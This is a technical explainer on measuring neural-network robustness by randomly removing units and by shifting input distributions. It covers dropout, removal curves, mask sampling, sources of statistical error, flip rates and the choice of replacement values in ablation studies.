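# Testing neural networks by removing units and transforming features

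## Units, dropout and distribution shift

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. People use these networks to label photographs, read medical scans and write text, and want to know how a trained network behaves when conditions get worse. Two kinds of test address this. In one, the experimenter removes randomly chosen internal parts of the network, many times over, and records how far its performance falls. In the other, the experimenter usually leaves the network whole and alters its input by growing amounts, for example by adding blur or noise, though some versions alter signals inside the network instead. Researchers usually call a network "robust" if it holds up in either test, although the two tests measure different things.

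### A network small enough to check by hand

Take images of only four pixels, a and b in the top row, c and d in the bottom row, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every image shows one bright line, and the task is to classify the line as vertical (a column) or horizontal (a row). Five internal units are enough:

- h₁ = max(0, a + c − b − d), positive when the left column is brighter
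- h₂ = max(0, b + d − a − c), positive when the right column is brighter
- h₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d), positive when the top row is brighter
- h₄ = max(0, c + d − a − b), positive when the bottom row is brighter
- h₅ = max(0, a − b), positive when the top left pixel is brighter than the top right

The score for "vertical" is h₁ + h₂ + h₅, the score for "horizontal" is h₃ + h₄, and the network outputs whichever answer scores higher.

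Each h is a neuron, the simplest sort of unit. A neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, here max(0, z). The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are the same for every image, but the activations change with the image. For example, an image with a bright left column (a = c = 1, b = d = 0) gives activations of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so "vertical" scores 3 and the other class scores 0. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between input and output is a hidden layer. Practical networks stack many hidden layers.

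Removing a unit means fixing its activation at a value that does not depend on the input, most simply zero, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. With h₁ set to zero, the network still classifies the left column correctly, by 1 to 0, because h₅ also responds to it. With h₁ and h₅ both set to zero, the scores tie. The right column has no backup unit, so setting h₂ alone to zero produces a tie.

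In image classifiers the natural unit is often larger than a neuron. Suppose the four weights of h₁ slide across an image of 28 by 28 pixels, stopping at every two-by-two patch. This produces a 27 by 27 grid of activations, called a feature map, which records where a bright area borders a darker one on its right. The sliding set of weights is called a filter, and a convolutional layer has many filters, each producing its own map. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a network trained to read house numbers that had 96, 128 and 256 filters in its three convolutional layers, followed by two ordinary layers of 2,048 neurons each. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) explains that dropping a few values in a map at random has little effect, because neighbouring values are highly correlated. Some training methods therefore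 drop entire maps, and for the same reason it makes sense to remove whole maps in a test.

Most language models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a list of numbers for every position in the text (512 numbers in the paper's base model). Components called attention heads move information between positions. From each position's list, a head computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position available to it, divides by √d, where d is the length of a key, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.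 After "the keys on the table", for instance, a head that gave most of its weight to "keys" could supply the information that the next verb should be plural.

Vaswani and colleagues used eight parallel heads in each attention block, each producing 64 numbers per position, and followed the attention with a feed-forward block of 2,048 hidden neurons. Removing a head means setting all 64 of its numbers to constants at every position, whereas removing a neuron means doing this to only one number per position. A claim that a transformer still works after losing 10% of its units therefore means little unless it specifies whether those units are heads or neurons.

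### Accuracy, chance level and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the network gives the right answer. It should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. This is 50% on a two-way test with equal numbers of each answer, and 10% on ten equally common digits. (When one class is more common than the others, always giving that class does better than random guessing and is the fairer baseline.) A fall from 90% to 50% removes all of the network's advantage over guessing on the two-way test, but only half of it on the ten-way test. Further damage to a network already at chance does not lower its accuracy.

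Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and evaluators record the probability it gave to the token that came next in the actual text. The average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, about the size in the English–German translation experiments of Vaswani and colleagues, gives a perplexity of 37,000. A damaged model can do far worse than uniform guessing if it puts almost all its probability on wrong tokens, which is one way perplexity behaves differently from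 accuracy under heavy damage.

### Dropout in training

Random removal began as a training technique. Large networks can overfit, which means they fit accidental patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new data. Srivastava and colleagues reduced this by removing units at random during training. For each training example, they drew a random mask, which keeps each unit in a layer with some probability, independently of the others, and sets the activations of the rest to zero. They then made the usual small correction to the weights, computed on the thinned network that remained. A network with n removable units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, so the five-unit network above has 32, all sharing one set of weights.

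Dropout is intended to reduce co-adaptation, in which a unit does nothing except fix the errors of particular other units. This can happen in ordinary training because the correction to each unit takes the current behaviour of all the others as given. If those other units are absent half the time, fixing their errors is less useful, and training favours units that are useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each have a better chance of causing havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

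Dropout clearly reduced test error on the house-number images, from 3.95% for the best convolutional network without dropout to 2.55% with dropout in every layer. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is more qualitative. It comes from two networks with 256 hidden neurons, trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, that had similar test error. Individual neurons in the network without dropout didn't seem to detect anything meaningful alone, whereas those in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it is a judgement based on pictures of the weights.

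The term "dropout probability" has two meanings. In the 2014 paper, p is the chance of keeping a unit, but in the textbook chapter *Dropout* and much of the later literature, it is the chance of dropping one. In this report, "dropout rate" always means the chance of dropping a unit, so a rate of 0.1 zeroes a tenth of the activations on average.

After training, practitioners normally turn dropout off and use the whole network, with a rescaling that compensates for the larger number of active units. Many large language models no longer use dropout even in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that such models typically go through their training text only once and so hardly overfit. They pretrained a BERT model and two Pythia models, of 160 million and 1.4 billion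 parameters, at various dropout rates, and the models trained without dropout had lower loss on withheld text. Testing a network by randomly removing units recreates a training condition only if the network was trained with dropout, and is otherwise entirely unlike anything in its training.

### Dropout left on after training

Srivastava and colleagues had already tried leaving dropout on at test time to check their shortcut of using the complete network. They averaged the predictions of many randomly thinned networks for each handwritten digit, and about 50 of these networks were enough to match the complete network's error rate.

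Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used the procedure to estimate uncertainty. They argued mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution of plausible weights instead of a single best setting. Each mask then acts as a sample from that distribution. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the trained network T times with a fresh mask each time. The mean of the T outputs is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of the model's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is the best-known use of inference-time dropout.

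"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" illustrates this with a digit classifier and an image of the numeral 1 rotated in twelve steps. As the image turned, the predicted class changed from 1 to 5 to 7. Over 100 passes with dropout on, the scores for the competing classes overlapped widely in the middle of the sequence. A single pass can still assign a high probability to "5" for such an image, but the spread across passes is a sign that a person should check it.

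A robustness test uses dropout at inference to evaluate the model rather than an individual input. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, ran 19 small and medium-sized transformers 100 times each on a balanced set of true/false items, so chance level was 50%. They computed the accuracy of each complete pass over the test items, rather than pooling the 100 outputs for each item into one prediction, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the 100 accuracies. Both numbers are necessary because a model that answers "true" to every item under every mask has a standard deviation of zero but an accuracy of only 50%.

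### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clear, sunny-day pictures and then used in the rain. The weights are the same, but the relation between pixels and correct answers may no longer be the one the network learned in training.

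Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe distribution shift more exactly in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world, each with its own distribution, and a shift as a change in the proportions of the mixture. Sometimes the test domains are absent from the training data, as when ecologists install a wildlife camera in a new place. In other cases, the training data includes every domain, but some are rare. In one of the datasets, the task is to classify the type of building or land use in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. This dataset contains far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. A model in their example reached an accuracy of 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa.

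Some distribution shifts do little harm to performance. Koh and colleagues chose datasets because performance dropped on them, and they list other shifts that they examined but left out because accuracy barely changed.

### Four meanings of robustness

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) calls robustness ill-defined and gives examples ranging from tolerance of inaccurate parameters to resistance against attackers. Four meanings of the term need to be distinguished.

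Engineers who think of neurons as hardware have long studied whether a network keeps working when it loses internal parts. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) treats each neuron as a physical component that can break independently, and cites experiments in which networks tolerated failures better when they had more neurons than the task required. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) examine how many neurons can fail at random before a network visibly loses function, and derive guarantees for small numbers of failures.

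*Robustness to altered inputs* concerns changes that an experimenter makes and controls. The common framework for images, described in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), began with 15 types of corruption, each simulated separately at five levels of severity. Because the experimenter sets the severity, they can plot accuracy against it.

The WILDS datasets measure *robustness to natural changes in data*. These changes have no set severity level. A new hospital may differ in its patients, microscopes and tissue staining all at once, and a test can only compare accuracy before and after the change. Many authors group natural changes with corruptions. For example, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 uses "corruption robustness" to cover both noisy signals and changes in the underlying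 data. That grouping is reasonable for a standard, but it assumes that a model that handles one well will also handle the other well.

*Adversarial robustness* is robustness against an opponent who deliberately searches for the most harmful change, usually a small change to the input. Random tests measure average performance, which can hide a case where the network fails. The four-pixel network illustrates this with removed units instead of changed pixels. There are ten ways to remove two of its five units, and nine of them leave the left column correctly classified. An opponent would remove h₁ and h₅, the only pair whose removal causes an error.

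The same network also shows that robustness in one sense does not guarantee robustness in another. The spare unit h₅ protects the network against the loss of h₁ but makes it less robust to a change in the input. Suppose an image has a bright top row and the top right pixel fades. Once that pixel's brightness falls below a third, h₁ and h₅ together outweigh h₃, and the network wrongly outputs "vertical". Without h₅, it would have been right at any brightness above zero. This made-up example proves only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in trained networks, and how often. The broader question is whether a network's ability to keep working with many of its units removed is evidence of how it will cope with blur, a new camera or an attacker, or only evidence that it has spare units.

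## How a random removal test is run and scored

In a random removal test, the experimenter does not retrain the network between measurements, so the remaining units cannot adjust to the removals.

### The procedure

A basic test has six steps:

1. Choose the type of unit to remove and the layers to remove it from.
2. Choose the removal fractions, for example 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
3. For one of these fractions, draw a random mask.
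4. Set the removed units to the replacement value and run every test item through the network.
5. Record whether each answer was right, and compute the accuracy of the run.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new masks and the same test items, then move on to the next fraction.

A removal fraction is a share of the units in the tested layers, so its meaning depends on which layers are tested. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ran the test on three image classifiers. In the smallest, which classified handwritten digits, they removed neurons from every hidden layer. In the two convolutional networks, they removed whole feature maps from only the last three layers. One of these networks, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, had 2,816 feature maps, 1,536 of them in the last three layers. Removing half of the tested units therefore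 removed 768 maps, or 27% of the network's total.

Running the test with a removal fraction of zero is a useful check on the software, because an intact network should give the same accuracy on every run. Caiado and Hahsler list the five language models that lost the most accuracy with dropout on. When the dropout rates were set to zero, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was exactly zero for four of these models and 1.3 percentage points for the fifth, ALBERT. Some other source of randomness must have been active in ALBERT, and it may also have affected that model's results with dropout on.

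### Mean accuracy and the area under the curve

Let c_ij be 1 if the network answers item i correctly under mask j, and 0 if it does not. With n items and M masks at one removal fraction, the accuracy of run j is

a_j = (1/n) Σᵢ c_ij

and the mean accuracy at that fraction is

Ā = (1/M) Σⱼ a_j = (1/(Mn)) Σⱼ Σᵢ c_ij

The removal curve plots Ā against the fraction removed. To compare networks by a single number, experimenters can compute the area under this curve. If they measured accuracy at fractions f₀ = 0, f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_T = 1, and joined the points with straight lines, the area is

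Area = Σₜ (fₜ − fₜ₋₁) × (Ā(fₜ₋₁) + Ā(fₜ)) / 2, summed from t = 1 to T

The horizontal axis has a length of 1, so the area under the curve equals the curve's average height. If the test covers a narrower range, normalising the area means dividing it by the width of the range, which again gives the average height.

A normalised area still depends on the chance level and on the accuracy of the intact network. On a two-way test, a network that falls to chance as soon as it loses one unit has an area slightly above 0.5, which a reader could mistake for a moderate score if they expect the scale to start at zero. A network with higher intact accuracy also gets a larger area, even if removal harms it just as fast. Morcos and colleagues largely avoided differences in intact accuracy by scoring their networks on the training images, where every intact network was close to 100% correct. Otherwise, it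 helps to subtract the chance level from the area and divide by the intact network's accuracy minus chance. A score of 1 then means that the network loses no accuracy at any fraction of units removed, and 0 means that it performs at chance throughout.

### An example with ten units

Suppose two networks answer true/false questions and each has ten removable units. Network A spreads the answer over all ten units and is always right as long as at least three remain. Network B keeps the answer in a single unit and is always right as long as that unit remains. When either network lacks the units it needs, it guesses and is right half the time.

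If the experimenter removes k units at random, the chance of removing B's essential unit is k/10. B's expected accuracy is therefore (1 − k/10) × 1 + (k/10) × 0.5, which simplifies to 1 − 0.05k.

| Units removed | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

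A's curve stays at 1.0 for the first seven of its ten steps, averages 0.75 over the eighth and stays at 0.5 for the last two, so its area is (7 + 0.75 + 1)/10 = 0.875. B's curve is a straight line from 1.0 to 0.5, so its area is 0.75. After the correction for chance, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5.

Network A is clearly more robust by area, but B is ahead with eight or nine units removed, so an experimenter who tested only heavy damage would rank B above A. Trained networks can show the same kind of reversal. In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) compared several training methods by dropping neurons' values after each block of an image classifier, with a probability of 25% or 40%. One method, Parseval training, limits how strongly each layer can amplify small changes. At 40%, networks trained this way had a lower average accuracy than ordinary networks, but Lassance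 and colleagues do not report this reversal at 25%.

The spacing of the fractions can also change the ranking. If the experimenter measures A and B only with zero, eight and ten units removed, the straight line between the first two points cuts off most of A's plateau. A's estimated area falls to 0.70, while B's remains 0.75. Morcos and colleagues suggest sampling the curve sparsely, or testing a single fraction, to monitor a network during training with less computation, but these shortcuts are reliable only if the curves have similar shapes.

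Each mask leaves B either perfect or at chance, although its averaged curve appears to decline gradually. With five units removed, B's accuracy is 1.0 under half of the masks and about 0.5 under the other half. Its mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is about 0.25, while A has the same accuracy under every mask. Publishing the spread or the individual curves would show this difference.

### Ways of drawing the masks

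There are two common ways to decide how many units a mask removes. The experimenter can remove a fixed number, such as exactly seven out of ten, or can remove each unit independently with probability p, as dropout does. Under independent removal, the number of missing units varies from mask to mask. With N units, its average is Np and its standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). The expected accuracy is a weighted average over every possible number of removed units:

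A(p) = Σₖ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ A(k)

In this formula, A(k) is the accuracy with exactly k units removed, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N units. Network A scores 1.0 with exactly seven units removed, but its expected accuracy at p = 0.7 is only 0.81 because about 38% of the masks remove eight or more. Network B scores 0.65 with both methods because its accuracy falls linearly with the number of units removed.

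The difference matters less in large layers. In a layer of 2,048 neurons at p = 0.7, the number removed has a standard deviation of about 21, or 1% of the layer. But in a layer of eight attention heads at p = 0.1, 43% of the masks remove no heads.

With a fixed number of removals, the experimenter can draw a fresh mask for each fraction or remove units cumulatively. In cumulative removal, which Morcos and colleagues used, the experimenter removes units one after another in a random order without restoring any, so each ordering produces a complete curve. The first k units in a random order are a random set of k units, so the two methods have the same expected accuracy at every k.

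Errors at different points on the same curve are related, because an ordering that happens to remove an important unit early lowers every later point. Ten orderings measured at 50 fractions therefore provide ten independent curves, not 500 independent measurements. Morcos and colleagues used ten orderings and showed the standard deviation across them.

A single ordering can be misleading. In network B, the area under one ordering's curve ranges from 0.525 when the essential unit is removed first to 0.975 when it is removed last. In one in five orderings, the essential unit is removed ninth or tenth, and B gets a larger area than A. The average over ten orderings still has a standard error of about 0.045. Using more masks or orderings reduces this error, but a random sample can easily miss a small set of units that are critical only in combination.

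Another choice is whether all items in a run share one mask. If they do, each run tests one particular damaged network. Ordinary dropout code, including the code in the PyTorch library that Caiado and Hahsler used, draws a separate mask for each item. This does not change the expected accuracy, but it can greatly reduce the spread between runs. For network B with five units removed and 200 test items, the standard deviation of run accuracy is about 25 points if all the items share a mask. If each item has its own mask, good and bad masks mostly cancel out within each run, and the standard deviation is about 3 points. A small spread across dropout runs is therefore not evidence that every damaged version of the network performs about equally well.

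### Masks, test items and training runs

The measured accuracy depends on which masks, test items and training run were used. Sampling more of one does not reduce the error from the others, so each source of variation needs separate treatment.

Suppose a network answers 80% of 200 items correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over 100 masks. Caiado and Hahsler report almost the same numbers, 79.6% and 1.61 points, for the most accurate of their models at a dropout rate of 0.1. The standard error due to masks is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of masks, 1.6/√100 = 0.16 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error due to items is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the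 number of items. With a = 0.8 and n = 200, it is 2.8 points, almost 18 times the error due to masks.

A 95% confidence interval would run from about 79.7% to 80.3% if based on the masks alone, and from about 74.5% to 85.5% if based on the items. The narrow interval is suitable for estimating how the network would do on these same 200 items under other masks, but it misleads readers who want to know how well the network handles questions of this kind.

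Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same criticism of language-model tests that report only the standard deviation across repeated runs. Wang splits the total variance of a score into the variance in expected score between questions and the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second part. In a removal test, the masks correspond to the repeated answers.

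This split also gives a better estimate for the 200-item example. A right-or-wrong score with a mean of 0.8 has a total variance of 0.16. If each item had its own mask in every run, a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs implies that masks account for 0.051 of that variance, since 200 × 0.016² = 0.051. Averaging over 100 masks removes almost all of this part and leaves about 0.109, so the standard error is √(0.109/200), or 2.3 points. The simple formula's estimate was somewhat too high. Even an unlimited number of masks could not bring the error much below 2.3 points, so the experimenter would need about 800 items to halve it.

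Miller gives a rule for deciding when to stop repeating. If the chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. For the same amount of computing, an experimenter who already has dozens of masks will usually gain more from new test items than from more masks, unless the test is meant to find rare, disastrous masks.

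Variation between training runs matters if the claim is about a training method or a type of network rather than one particular set of weights. Networks trained in the same way can respond differently to removal if they start from different random weights or see the same examples in a different order. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons between two equally good training methods scored on a shared test set. When the variation between training runs was large, 95% confidence intervals computed by resampling only the test items contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding more training runs did not help, because the intervals did not account for the variation between them.

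The choice of what to resample can change a study's conclusion. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. They used these copies to compare two ways of reducing gender bias, which they measured over 60 occupations. When they resampled only the training runs, the difference between the methods seemed well established, with a p-value of 0.005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference.) Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence of any difference.

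Published removal tests differ in how many training runs they cover. Lassance and colleagues trained ten networks with each method and repeated each removal test 40 times. Morcos and colleagues tested several trained networks in some experiments, with ten orderings for each. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned their models with a single random seed, so their results cover 19 particular sets of weights and don't show whether the same model fine-tuned with another seed would have been equally stable.

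Testing ten networks with forty masks each gives 400 accuracies, but only ten independent observations about the training method. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls treating all 400 as independent "pseudoreplication". The simplest remedy is to average the forty accuracies for each network and analyse the ten averages. If these averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for their mean is about ±0.7 points. Treating 400 accuracies with the same standard deviation as independent would give ±0.1 points.

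If the three kinds of variation are independent, their variances add. For R trained networks, n shared items and M masks per network, the variance of the overall mean is roughly

σ²(training)/R + σ²(items)/n + σ²(masks)/(RM)

This leaves out interactions, such as a mask that harms only one type of question. It also covers only what the experimenter sampled at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which averaging reduces, from variation due to fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method, which averaging does not reduce. In a removal test, the type of unit, the layers and the replacement value are fixed choices. Even a thousand masks that all set feature maps to zero would not show the effect of another replacement value.

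### Answers that flip while accuracy stays constant

Suppose an intact network answers 160 of 200 items correctly. After a removal, it gets 20 of those 160 wrong and 20 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, although one answer in five has changed between right and wrong. The flip rate measures this change. For mask j, it is

F_j = (1/n) Σᵢ |c_ij − c_i0|

where c_i0 records whether the intact network was right on item i. The flip rate can never be smaller than the change in accuracy, but it can be much larger.

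Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Most of their experiments used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. They also removed layers from the end of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed, even where accuracy had hardly changed. Removing layers in order is a much larger change than removing single units at random, but accuracy can hide changed answers in both cases.

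Damage can correct as many answers as it spoils, even when an accurate model has few wrong answers to correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin in probability between the model's top two options. Wrong answers tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In one case, 4-bit compression of a 70-billion-parameter model changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU and 5.0% of its right ones. The changed wrong answers also became correct slightly more often than chance would predict.

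The flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would have raised the totals on MMLU by about 43%. Such changes cannot occur on true/false items, which have only one wrong answer.

Some answers may also flip without any damage, for example after a restart or a change in how many items the computer processes at once. The number of these flips is a baseline, and only flips in excess of it are evidence of damage. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision-making model can become before its decisions change, measures such a baseline.

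The flip rate also affects how precisely a test can measure a fall in accuracy. Miller recommends comparing models by the difference in their scores on each item, because many questions are easy or hard for both. For right-or-wrong items, the standard error of a fall D with a flip rate F is √((F − D²)/n). With 200 items and a fall of 5 points, the standard error is 1.8 points if 7% of the answers flipped and 3.5 points if 25% did. The fall is clearly distinguishable from zero only in the first case.

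A mask can also weaken the network's confidence without changing any answers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Prediction Variation Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, measured this for each input, typically over 100 dropout runs. For tasks with several classes, they averaged the probabilities from all runs, then summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, between each run's probabilities and that average. An input can have a high score even if the network classifies it correctly in every run.

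### Single runs and averaged predictions

The mean accuracy of single runs, Ā, often differs from the accuracy of pooled predictions, which combine those runs' outputs into one answer per item.

Suppose a network gets each item right under 60% of the masks. Its average accuracy across runs is 60%, but a majority vote over many masks would get every item right. If it got each item right under only 40% of them, the vote would get every item wrong. Voting in effect rounds each item's success rate to 1 or 0. Miller works through the same arithmetic for true/false questions when discussing sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. If success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their mean is 2/3, but three quarters of them are above 1/2, so rounding raises the score to 3/4.

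Averaging probabilities also differs from voting. If three masks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57 and the combined answer is right, but a majority vote would be wrong. The mean accuracy of the three runs is one third.

The two ways of scoring can give very different results for Network B. Suppose each mask removes nine of its ten units, and the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5 whenever the essential unit is missing. Its mean accuracy over single runs is then 0.55. Averaging its probabilities for each item over 100 masks instead gives the right prediction on practically every item, because the network favours the correct answer under the ten or so masks that keep the essential unit and favours neither answer under the rest. Network A's accuracy stays at 0.5 because it has no information left under any of these masks.

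The averaged score suits Monte Carlo dropout, where people use the combined output as their prediction. For a test of tolerance to lost units, the accuracy of single runs is more relevant, because averaging over many masks requires access to all ten of B's units. A network that had really lost nine of them would have only one mask to run.

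## What is put in place of a removed unit

A layer computes its output from a fixed set of inputs and needs a number for each, so an experimenter who removes a unit must put a value in its place. If a heating system's temperature sensor fails and sends a reading of 0 °C, the boiler runs all night as if the house were that cold. Likewise, replacing a unit's output with zero can send later layers a misleading signal instead of no signal.

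The five-unit network that classifies lines in four-pixel images shows how much the inserted number can matter. Its four simplest images each have one fully bright line and two black pixels. The unit h₂ has an activation of 2 on the right column and 0 on the other three images. Replacing this activation with 0, 0.5 or 3 on every image removes the same information but gives different accuracies. With h₂ at 0, the right column ends in the tie described earlier, so accuracy is 87.5% if a tie counts as half right. Setting h₂ to 0.5, its mean over the four images, causes no errors, because "vertical" now wins by 0.5 to 0 on the right column and "horizontal" still wins by 2 to 0.5 on the two rows. Setting it to 3 makes the network classify both rows as vertical, and accuracy falls to 50%.

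### Common replacement values

Let A(x) be the unit's activation on input x, M(x) the network's output, and M(x, a) the output when the experimenter sets the unit to a and lets the later layers run as usual. X′ is another input, drawn at random from the same data and independently of x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare these replacements:

| Replacement | Value inserted for input x | Depends on x? |
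|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | No |
| Resampled | A(X′) | No |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Yes |
| Optimal | the constant a* that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | No |

E is the average over the data, and L is a loss that measures how far the damaged network's output is from the intact network's. π(x) is a copy of x with only the detail under study changed. For example, it might be the same sentence with different names. Counterfactual replacement is not strictly a removal, because the inserted value still carries information about x, such as the sentence's length and most of its wording.

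Replacing an activation with zero removes more than replacing it with its mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into its average and its variation around it, A(x) = μ + δ(x). Zeroing removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only δ(x). Suppose an activation averages 5 and varies by about 0.1, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies it by 2. Mean replacement changes that neuron's sum by about 0.2, but zeroing changes it by about 10. The constant part carries no information about any particular input, but the later weights were trained with it present.

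In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) see an advantage in using mean or resampled values. Both delete what varies across a chosen set of inputs and preserve what is constant, so a researcher can study one narrow skill without also disabling general grammar. The result depends on the chosen inputs. For example, if every test sentence is in English, mean replacement preserves whatever the unit contributes to all English text.

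To compute the mean, Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each position in the text. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so an average there could have identified the prompt it came from. To prevent this, they pooled the later positions. They also left the first position untouched, because it always holds the same padding token and attention heads may read from it when no other token is especially relevant.

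### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. The inserted value may fit a different input, so the network responds as if it had received that one. It may also conflict with the remaining units in a way that never occurred in training, which can make later activations incoherent.

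In the simplest example, two inputs, x and x′, have different correct labels, and the network relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing and the network handles this sensibly, it gives each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts A(x′), the component's activation on x′, while the network processes x, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur even when every activation is normal.

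Researchers often object to a replacement value because it takes the network "out of distribution", meaning that the resulting activations do not resemble any from training. Li and Janson point out that nearly every change to an internal unit does this. A neuron's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from those of the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone creates a combination that practically never occurred in training. Such a combination is harmful only if it changes what the later layers compute. In the five-unit network, h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive, because one requires a brighter left column and the other a brighter right column. Setting h₂ to 0.5 on the left-column image makes both positive, and the network still classifies the image correctly.

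Zero is a much safer replacement value if the network was trained with dropout. The later layers have adapted to zeros that carry no information, so the loss after zeroing a unit measures the effect of deleting it fairly accurately. But dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many units, which lowers the measured importance of each one. Retraining a network with dropout to test it would therefore produce a different network. In a language model pretrained without dropout, there is no general reason to expect zero to be neutral.

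### The smallest possible loss gap

Li and Janson define a component's importance by the loss gap, Δ, which is the average loss L after the replacement. Because L compares the damaged network with the intact one, the gap is zero if the replacement changes nothing. They then prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest gap of any replacement that is independent of the input:

1. Let g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] be the gap when the experimenter inserts the constant a. By definition, a* is the constant for which g is smallest.
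2. Any other replacement of this kind inserts a value V, either fixed or random, that is independent of X.
3. Consider only the runs in which V happens to equal a. Because V is independent of X, the inputs in these runs are still an ordinary sample of the data, so their average loss is g(a).
4. The overall gap is therefore Δ = E[g(V)], a weighted average of values of g. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value, so g(a*) ≤ Δ.

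Unit h₂ illustrates the last step, with the error rate used instead of the loss. Resampling inserts 0 three quarters of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. Accuracy is 87.5% with a constant 0 and 75% with a constant 2, so resampling gives the weighted average, 84.4%. Any constant between 0 and 2 gives 100%. The network can classify these four images without h₂'s information, because a small fixed contribution toward "vertical" is enough whenever no other unit detects a row.

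The proof does not cover counterfactual replacement, because step 3 fails if the inserted value depends on the input.

Li and Janson attribute any excess over the optimal gap entirely to spoofing, because a* achieves a lower loss without giving the network any more information about the input. The optimal gap may also include some spoofing if every possible value is at least slightly misleading.

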